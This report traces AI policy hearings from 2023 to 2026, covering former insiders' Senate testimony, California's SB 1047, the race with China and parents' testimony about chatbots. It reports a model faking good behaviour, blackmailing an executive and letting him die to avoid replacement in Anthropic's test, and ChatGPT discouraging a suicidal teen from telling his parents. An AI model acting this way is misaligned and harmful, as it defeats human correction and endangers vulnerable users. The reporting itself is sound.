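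The result changes if the briefing also persuades her to hold more hearings on AI. If she has twelve days to divide in the same way, deepfakes get 7.7. So extinction warnings could either take a legislature's time from other AI subjects or bring AI time that would otherwise have gone to something else. Schumer's series suggests that they can bring AI more time, since he added nine forums to the ordinary hearings and devoted only one to doomsday. But one series under one senator is a small sample, and nobody knows what he would have organised without the warnings.

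Hoes limited her conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A review published in September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also treats her result as evidence about individuals and leaves open how such discussion affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

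Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. A legislator who wants votes would therefore do better with a hearing on chatbots and teenagers than with one on loss of control. That makes extinction less likely to dominate committee hearings, but the study measured what moves the public, not what committees do. To learn whether extinction talk has displaced present harms, researchers would have to count hearing days, witnesses and bills for each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and allow for the overall growth in AI hearings. No such count appears to have been published.

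## 2024: company insiders before the Senate, and California's hearings on a catastrophic-risk bill

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee, which had earlier heard from people who ran AI companies, heard from people who had left them. Senator Blumenthal's office said in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the hearing would explore guardrails to protect consumers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto SB 1047, a bill on AI capable of causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. California's legislators had already had to decide which companies the bill would bind, while the senators could praise a safeguard without making that choice.

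Four witnesses testified under oath. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could control AI systems, and resigned in February. David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Margaret Mitchell as a former Google researcher, although by then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

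### What the insiders had seen

Toner (2024) argued in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that the public and the companies differ most over AGI. Outsiders treat it as science fiction or marketing, while the companies' engineers treat it as a serious goal that many of them expect to reach within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also think it could end in disaster, and she quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Her testimony shows what people in the companies believe, but they could be wrong. She said she did not know how soon smarter-than-human AI would come or how hard it would be to control.

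Toner had firmer evidence about safeguards. She wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for approval from the joint board that it and OpenAI had set up to approve new releases. Later, OpenAI launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside the company complained that OpenAI had not fully carried out the safety work it had promised.

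Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before every release. When he asked if it was accurate, Toner said one could describe the company's work that way, but that the statement would be true whether a safety team helped design a product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before launch.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) described it as plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. Saunders pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, which he said had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. But according to OpenAI's announcement, the system ranked around the middle under the contestants' rules and passed the gold-medal score only when it could submit 10,000 attempts at each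 problem. At the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, or by around September 2027, at 10 percent or more, though he said it would probably take longer.

He wrote that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers there steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the team responsible for controlling future systems had broken up after its leaders struggled to get resources. He also said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that a company in a hurry might miss such an ability in a later model. He asked for outside testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, and legal protection for employees who report problems.

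Mitchell mainly argued that developers could predict much of the harm their systems cause if they studied the training data. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, recalled giving an early system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system remarked on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful comments. She wanted public money for research on how training data shape behaviour, and a legal duty to document data and foreseeable harms before release.

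Harris (2024) called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". He told the senators that Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018 to make its users' time more worthwhile, and that TikTok took the audience. Facebook, he said, was now promoting much the same videos to win it back. TikTok surely grew for other reasons too, but Harris also reported that both safety teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. He asked for laws that would make AI companies liable for their products and require hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated material.

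The witnesses came from three companies and described the same incentives. Saunders said OpenAI often set a release date and then worked out how much safety testing would fit. Harris and Mitchell said that preventing harm does little for an engineer's career, because nobody can prove that a scandal would otherwise have happened.

### The authority of a former employee

Executives know what their companies do but have an incentive to present it well, while professors such as Russell have no product to defend but usually have to judge the companies from outside. Saunders could tell the senators that he could have got round the access controls himself. He had also had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their equity.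 Hawley contrasted the four witnesses with the executives who had testified earlier and who "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying".

Inside knowledge goes out of date, however. Saunders had been gone from OpenAI for seven months, and Toner for ten. Toner still had confidentiality obligations, so she relied on incidents that were already public. People who resign over safety may also be more pessimistic than those who stay, and nobody on the panel spoke for OpenAI. A senator could check what Saunders said about access controls by demanding the company's records. His three years at OpenAI also gave him relevant experience for forecasting AGI, but no record could confirm that forecast.

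Most senators asked about subjects other than catastrophic risk. In Hendrix's transcript, Klobuchar asked about pay for journalists and faked recordings of candidates, Blackburn about Meta's use of people's photographs, and Kennedy about whether a robot should have to tell people it was a robot. Durbin asked how the government could regulate an industry it did not understand, and Mitchell replied that it could hire the experts, though companies were offering them million-dollar packages. Toner had mentioned "literal human extinction" in her opening statement, but no senator asked her about it. Blackburn came closest to raising loss of control when she asked how a system that can act differs from one that can only think. Toner said companies were already adding software to chatbots to let them act on their own, but the results so far were basic.

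### The case for shared remedies

Toner had come to the hearing with a way around the dispute between people who fear catastrophe and people who want action on present harms. Three weeks earlier, Arnold and Toner (2024) had argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the feud between these camps, which they called "doomers" and "ethicists", was weakening opposition to industry lobbyists. They wrote that several policies would satisfy both camps on their own terms.

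Transparency is one measure that addresses both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. Blumenthal cited a Stanford report that had found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in data used to train AI. An inspector who examined training data for such images could also look for bomb-making instructions. Mitchell concluded that although people disagree about whether current harms or existential risk should come first, "the solutions are largely the same".

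Independent testing also serves both those concerned about catastrophic risks and those concerned about near-term harms, because companies can now choose which results to publish about bioweapons and bias. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor has certified them, and that the government supervise these auditors as it does those who check public companies' accounts. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements and inspect material that a company would never publish.

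Whistleblower protection may be the best example. The usual laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but Toner explained that many worrying practices in AI are legal. An engineer therefore has little protection for reporting that the company skipped a test for dangerous biological knowledge or ignored a test for bias that no law requires. Saunders wanted protection for anyone reporting a serious risk to society, and a named office to call. Mitchell said she had to teach herself the difference between blowing the whistle and breaking a confidentiality agreement.

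Harris, a sociologist who had worked on bias and deepfakes, supported the argument from his own experience. Russell had invited him to conferences with hundreds of computer scientists who had dedicated their careers to preventing human extinction. Harris was unsure what to make of their fears, but he found almost no disagreement on policy. They too wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many wanted a way to trace AI-generated material. Everyone at those conferences presumably favoured regulation already, so his experience is weak evidence of whether such a coalition could persuade anyone else. Blumenthal liked the story and agreed that it hardly mattered when AGI would arrive, since people were already abusing AI and Congress had to act now.

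### Where the two camps part

The choice between an audit and a pause depends heavily on when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is 20 years away, a government can train auditors and improve its tests as it goes, but if it is three years away, the auditors may have barely started work. None of the four witnesses asked for a pause. An audit would not satisfy someone who shares Bourgon's view that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe, because it would only describe a system he thinks should not exist. Bans on particular uses divide people in much the same way. Whittaker had told the House in 2019 that perfectly accurate surveillance would still threaten people's freedom. On that view, an audit certifying its accuracy would only help the seller.

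Supporters of the same test can disagree about which systems should face it. Saunders favoured testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding requirements only once a model reached a set level, which would leave out a simple tenant-screening program. Mitchell wanted developers to demonstrate fair treatment across protected groups, but a chatbot could treat those groups fairly and still explain how to make a virus more dangerous. Auditors would also need different skills and information. Those checking a lender need its decisions on real applicants, while those checking a frontier model for biological danger need expertise in pathogens and access to the model before its release.

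Mitchell's claim that the solutions are largely the same also depends on whether models can do things that have no counterpart in their training data, and she acknowledged that researchers disagree about this. She thought a system would be most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contained something similar, so careful choice of data would reduce both discrimination and deception. Saunders worried about systems that find new ways to manipulate the people supervising them. Developers reward a model when it appears to behave well, so a model might learn to fake good behavior without any example to copy. If he is right, choosing data carefully would remove some dangers but not the one he feared most.

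Some disputes did not follow the division between the two camps. Harris opposed any exemption for open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, because a company can never get them back. His example was a present harm, an image generator trained on child abuse material. Bengio had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 because he feared misuse and loss of control. Mitchell, whose employer hosts such models, preferred degrees of openness, with some models available only to people who identify themselves or complete training.

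Arnold and Toner admitted that their policies were not a comprehensive agenda. Toner told the senators that the measures would "in no way impede" further innovation. That makes them easier to pass, but it also means they would not stop a company from building a system that the tests showed to be dangerous. Toner treated them as groundwork that would let the government increase its oversight later.

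Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework for a law a year earlier, which included licences, an oversight body and liability, but they still had no bill text to show their colleagues. Blumenthal thanked Durbin for supporting the framework but said he would not hold him to supporting the bill "because the text is important". In closing, he predicted that they would not all agree on what a "light touch" meant.

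### The numbers in SB 1047

Harris, who had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, told Blumenthal that he had seen industry lobbyists in Sacramento ask legislators at the last moment to change "shall" to "may". Nobody at the hearing mentioned SB 1047, although Saunders had publicly supported it in August in a letter with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors were roughly the alliance that Arnold and Toner had in mind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked mainly on catastrophic risk, and Economic Security California Action worked on economic policy. Encode Justice was a youth group that had first campaigned against risk-scoring algorithms in the bail system.

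The final text defined a "critical harm" as one of four things that an AI model causes or materially enables:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
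- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

The bill required operators of computing clusters to have written policies for identifying and assessing customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Its other duties fell mainly on the developers of such models, who had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, refrain from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill therefore included nearly all the shared remedies, but only for models and harms above its thresholds. If a hiring program that cost $2 million to train wrongly rejected 50,000 people, and each lost $6,000 in wages,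 the bill would not have covered the $300 million in damage. The program is too small, the loss is under $500 million, and unlawful discrimination in hiring is ordinarily a civil matter.

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An amendment in June added the condition that this computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. With chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour. At $1.40 an hour, the same training would cost $97 million, and the bill would not cover the model. The state could have revised the calculation threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold.

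### From committee to veto

Committees in the California legislature hold hearings on specific bills. Before each hearing, their staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, sets out arguments for and against it, and lists the organisations on each side. The committee then usually hears a couple of main witnesses from each side for a few minutes, and everyone else gives only a name and a position. Policy committees of the state Senate approved the catastrophic-risk bill in April, and the full Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees approved it in June and July.

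The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, led the organised opposition. Opponents argued that a developer cannot foresee what others will do with a model, that the threat of liability would discourage companies from sharing models openly, and that Congress should set the rules. OpenAI made the last point in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who both helped invent modern AI, supported the bill, as did Russell.

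The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost, made the most important changes to the bill on 15 August. At hearings like this one, the committee takes no testimony, and the chair announces what will happen to hundreds of bills. Many of the changes followed requests from Anthropic.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent that risk |
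| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board in an existing agency |
| Penalties for unsafe practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat, though a court could still order a company to stop |
| Models that others retrain | No minimum spending for the person retraining to take on the duties | That person takes on the duties after spending $10 million |

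The change to penalties weakened the bill most against catastrophic harms. A fine would come too late after an engineered pandemic, as would the lawsuits Hawley had proposed in 2023, and the company might not survive to pay it. But prosecutors would no longer have had to convince a court that a safety plan was inadequate when nothing had gone wrong. Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he was not certain.

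Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House Science Committee, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She was right about its scope, but the legislature was considering other AI bills in the same session, including the two Harris had worked on, so members did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk. The Assembly passed SB 1047 in late August by about three to one.

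On 17 September, the day of the Senate hearing, Newsom signed both of Harris's bills. He told an audience in San Francisco the same day that he had to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones, and that he couldn't "solve for everything". He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Two weeks after the signing, a federal judge blocked most of one of the deepfake laws on free-speech grounds.

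In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone. But he rejected the bill's threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

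His point about small models is fair, but legislators had added the $100 million condition to reassure smaller companies, and a bill covering them would have met even more resistance. He preferred to judge a system by where it is used, which is close to what IBM's Montgomery had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Hirono's objection to her plan applies to his approach too, since people can use the same chatbot for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

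Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

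## 2025 to mid-2026: competition with China, and parents' testimony on chatbots

In 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, competition with China and the safety of children displaced the agenda of 2023. Because of the competition with China, members now usually asked how to help AI companies move faster, rather than how to restrain them. Children became a major subject after several parents told the Senate that chatbots had harmed their sons, two of whom had died. Members heard many warnings of disaster on both subjects, but few were about the kind of disaster Bengio and Russell had described.

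### Altman's return to the Senate

Ted Cruz, who had chaired the first congressional hearing on AI in 2016, now chaired the full Senate Commerce Committee. He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the 8 May 2025 hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. All four witnesses came from companies that sold AI or the equipment it runs on: Altman; Brad Smith of Microsoft; Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD; and Michael Intrator, head of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

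In the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Su and Smith agreed, and Smith also warned against approval requirements in the states. Intrator said only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction. In an interview for Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz said all four witnesses had agreed that heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous. That is accurate for Altman but overstates what Intrator said.

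Cruz cited California's SB 1047 as his example of creeping European regulation and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the legislature had passed it by large majorities before Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required companies to get the state's permission to release a model. None of the four witnesses corrected him in their answers.

Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, which is a form of prior approval. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford compared the two appearances and asked what had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the question in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

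When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. He added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He thought standards from NIST could be helpful but were not needed.

Altman had told Hirono in 2023 that licences were meant for the approach to AGI. OpenAI's Brockman had estimated in 2016 that AGI was 10 to 100 years away. In his written statement of 2025, Altman put it much closer, writing that OpenAI was confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, licences had become more urgent, but he did not explain why he no longer wanted them.

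Altman was no more forthcoming in his written answers after the hearing. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether the government should ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. In 2023 Altman had suggested that a model able to manipulate people's beliefs should need a licence. This time he wrote that OpenAI's systems had robust guardrails and no agenda of their own, but did not say whether he favoured a ban.

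Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about Skynet knowing that these executives were "behind the wheel", then asked each of them for five words on how to win the race. Smith mentioned pandemics and nuclear weapons when listing uses of exported chips that the government should forbid. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, a name for the point at which AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Altman said AI tools would help create their successors, and that people should approach this with "humility and some caution".

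### The case for speed

Cruz, the executives and several House members each used parts of an argument that nobody set out in full. It holds that the country that leads in AI will have the stronger economy and army, and will decide how everyone else uses the technology. Altman said America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, put China two to six months behind on language models. The argument continues that each safety rule takes time to satisfy and so shortens the lead, while China will not delay its own companies in the same way. On this view, a law meant to prevent a catastrophe would cause one, because enough delay would give the lead to the Chinese Communist Party, which would use it for surveillance at home and coercion abroad.

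The last step makes this an argument about catastrophic risk as well as trade. Cruz told Fox Business that losing the race would be "catastrophic". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said at a House hearing in June that the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for the rest of the world (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

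People who worry about unsafe AI have their own reason to accept the argument, because if the companies with safety teams slow down, companies without them may build the most capable systems. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House committee that Anthropic had studied models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they had the same dangerous abilities as American models but lacked the measures American developers take to reduce them. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a poster on which DeepSeek complied with a request to write a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused the same request.

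The evidence that regulation makes countries fall behind in technology came mostly from Europe. Cruz said that the European and American economies were nearly the same size in 1993, that the American economy was now more than 50 percent larger, and that EU firms received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups. But he credited American growth to shale gas as well as technology, and most of the gap opened before Europe had any law on AI.

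Altman gave a more direct example, saying that OpenAI's users in the European Union often waited for new features while the company completed a long process there. This shows that rules can delay a release, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would delay research, because OpenAI still built the features and offered them elsewhere. The delay would matter more if the United States adopted such rules, since Altman argued that a company improves its products by watching how people use them, and OpenAI would least like to wait in America.

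### Objections to the case for speed

Schatz objected that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. Cruz had asked the witnesses to condemn the most burdensome form of regulation, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on lighter forms, such as a duty to publish test results.

How much a rule shortens the US lead depends on its design. Suppose the United States is 26 weeks ahead of China and a mandatory test adds three weeks before each release. If a company can train its next model while it waits, it releases every model three weeks late and the lead settles at 23 weeks. If it must stop all work until the test is finished, and builds four models a year, it loses 12 weeks a year and the lead is gone in a little over two years. A lead of about nine weeks, the short end of Schmitt's estimate, would be gone in nine months. The need for speed is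 therefore a good argument against a rule that halts development, but a rather weak one against a rule that delays a finished product by a few weeks.

Export controls can slow China's AI developers too. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House committee that what matters is the two countries' relative speed. Clark and Beall both said that AI competition depends on computing power, and both wanted stricter controls on advanced chips. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 of these chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. If export controls delay Chinese developers as much as safety tests delay American ones, the gap between them stays the same.

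In May, the executives had wanted nearly the opposite policy on chips. They welcomed Trump's plan to scrap a Biden rule that restricted chip exports to most of the world, because they saw the race as one for customers. Smith said that 78 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and that the winner would be the country whose technology those people adopted. Mowshowitz complained that selling chips so widely would give away America's advantage in computing power in the name of winning. Both policies can sound sensible at a hearing if nobody has to say which race they are for. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what exactly the race was, and Altman replied that he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from the chips to ChatGPT.

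Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, suspected that nobody in China was having a similar discussion about the risks. He offered no evidence, and since August 2023 China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering chatbots to the public. The rules mostly concern political content, which fits Clark's remark that DeepSeek mainly tested whether its models conformed to party doctrine. But they are a form of prior approval, and DeepSeek caught up a long way while they were in force.

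The argument also assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. Fox Business recalled a podcast on which Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the chance at 20 percent within a decade, and Cruz said that he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". Cruz's preference makes sense if the robots obey their owners. If they don't, it matters little which country built them, and building them first only brings the danger sooner. The loss-of-control argument could be wrong, but competition with China doesn't refute it.

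### Loss of control at a hearing on China

Beall built his testimony around this distinction when the House Select Committee on China met on 25 June 2025. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, had called the hearing to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025), and he opened it by declaring a new Cold War. Beall said there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

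He wanted America to compete hard in the first race and prepare for the second. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure how easily people might lose control of AI models or turn them into weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted narrow talks with Beijing on limits each side could verify, which was a considerable concession before a committee that exists to oppose the Chinese Communist Party.

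Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, called winning the competition with China "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". He expected what Anthropic calls powerful AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. As evidence of the danger, he described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers made it an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but nobody had yet seen this happen in real use.

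The step in the loss-of-control argument that witnesses had found hardest to explain in five minutes was why a system with the wrong goal would resist correction. An experiment of this kind gave members some evidence of such resistance, so they no longer had to take the idea on trust. However, Anthropic had written the scenario and closed off most of the model's other ways to avoid replacement. In a paper published five days before the hearing, the company reported blackmail in 96 percent of runs of one version. Because the situation was extreme, that rate is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in an actual office.

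Seven years after the House Science Committee first put AGI on its agenda, members of both parties asked about loss of control. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control. He also asked Clark about a more extreme version of the experiment, in which the model could let the executive die to save itself, and Clark confirmed that it had sometimes done so. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everybody, but she had run out of time and requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised recursive self-improvement, as Mace had at the close of her 2023 hearing. Clark said nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tried blackmail, and Beall called automated AI research "the very clear red line in which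 the danger starts".

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, whereas nobody would know if Chinese models behaved in the same way. Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better", and he had reason to doubt. Clark's turn to Chinese models suited the subject of the hearing better than it suited the evidence, since he had just said that every major laboratory's models had this fault. Publishing the fault tells people that it exists, but Clark didn't describe a cure.

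The sharpest exchange was about speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he thought safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed. He said car makers had expanded their market by adding airbags and seat belts, and that making AI trustworthy would help America sell more of it. Johnson wanted to believe him. Asked whether too much safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said "Absolutely", and worried more that the country would restrict itself too much.

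The comparison with cars works for faults that a buyer can notice. A customer will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent court cases, just as she will pay for an airbag. She has much less reason to pay extra for a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a virus, since she gets the same protection whether or not her chatbot has it. Legislators usually require that kind of safeguard. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether high-risk AI should have to pass an outside check. Clark said it was too early, because experts first had to design and agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He had proposed government testing to the House Science Committee in 2019, and such testing was still voluntary.

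Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the session the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history. That is a fair description of the questions, but most of the firm proposals concerned chips, electricity and Chinese models. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced a bill that day to keep Chinese and Russian AI out of the federal government, while Krishnamoorthi was still working on a proposal to require AGI to share human values. Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, had time for answers from only two witnesses. Clark (2025) replied in writing on 10 September in *Questions for the Record*, beginning with Anthropic's commitment to building responsible and safe AI.

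### Dominance and theft in June 2026

Competition was still a standard subject a year later. On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing whose title included the phrase "American Dominance". Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported support from both parties for keeping the US lead in AI. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future.

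Two weeks later, exactly a year after Clark and Beall had testified, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on theft, *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported testimony that China had long stolen other technology and was now stealing advances in AI, which would benefit its military first. John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, agreed that such theft needed checking but called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," warning against measures that treat students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects.

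The risk of theft complicates the argument for developing AI quickly to stay ahead of China. If Chinese agents can copy an American model soon after a company trains it, training it sooner also helps China get it sooner. Saunders had told the Senate in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could at times have stolen the company's most advanced models. A company may keep more of its lead by spending two months improving its security than by spending them training a better model that could be stolen. Senators argued about China again on 30 September 2026, at a hearing on AI agents that had escaped their makers' control.

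### The parents' hearing of September 2025

Cruz's hearing in May also included a short exchange about children. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said he doubted that Altman, a new father, wanted his child's best friend to be an AI bot. Altman said he did not. He added that people were relying on AI more and more for emotional support, and that he thought companies had to watch this very carefully.

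In April 2025 a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. On 16 September his father, Matthew Raine, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley.

Raine said his son Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. After Adam's death, the family found that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and had offered to write a farewell note. By Raine's count, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Raine recalled that on the day Adam died, Altman had talked publicly about releasing AI systems while the stakes were relatively low. Raine asked, "Low stakes for whom?"

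Megan Garcia of Florida lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. She said one character behaved as a romantic partner, another claimed to be a licensed therapist, and none told him to seek help from a person when he spoke of suicide. She had not been allowed to see all of his last messages because the company claimed they were confidential. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her autistic son began to harm himself after using the same service and now lived in a residential treatment centre. The company had tried to move her lawsuit into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

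Two experts tried to show how typical these cases were. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, cited its national survey, in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association explained that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval, which a chatbot can supply without limit. He wanted companies to stop chatbots from posing as psychologists and asked for independent research on how chatbots affect children.

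No AI company testified, though Hawley said that Meta and others had received invitations. That morning, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages and would try to reach the parents of a minor who was thinking of suicide. Character.AI expressed sympathy for the families and pointed to its safety features and its notices that the characters are not real people. OpenAI later denied in court that it had caused Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

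Senators of both parties took the parents' side. Hawley, who had asked Altman in 2023 why Congress shouldn't just let people sue, wanted families to be able to take their cases to court. Richard Blumenthal compared the chatbots to cars with defective brakes. Six weeks later the two introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. They had taken two years after publishing their 2023 framework to introduce a bill to have the government test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

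### A chat log and a forecast

A bereaved parent can name the person who was harmed, the product and the company that made it. The conversations still exist, so a court can order the company to produce them for lawyers on both sides to read. A senator doesn't need a theory of how AI thinks to judge whether a product should offer to help a child with a suicide note.

It is harder to show that the product caused the death. Many things contribute to a suicide, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. A committee also cannot judge from a few cases how common the harm is, and the survey Torney cited measured use rather than harm. In a hypothetical country where 1,000 teenagers die by suicide each year and 70 percent of all teenagers use chatbots, one would expect about 700 of those who died to have used chatbots even if chatbots had no effect. Some would have talked to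 them about suicide. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who did and did not use them.

The parents were also suing the companies, so they had an interest in the outcome, and the committee had chosen them from among many families. These doubts concern how widespread the problem is and do not weaken the objection to what the logs contain. A legislator can reasonably forbid a product from encouraging a child's suicidal thoughts before anyone has measured how many children it affects.

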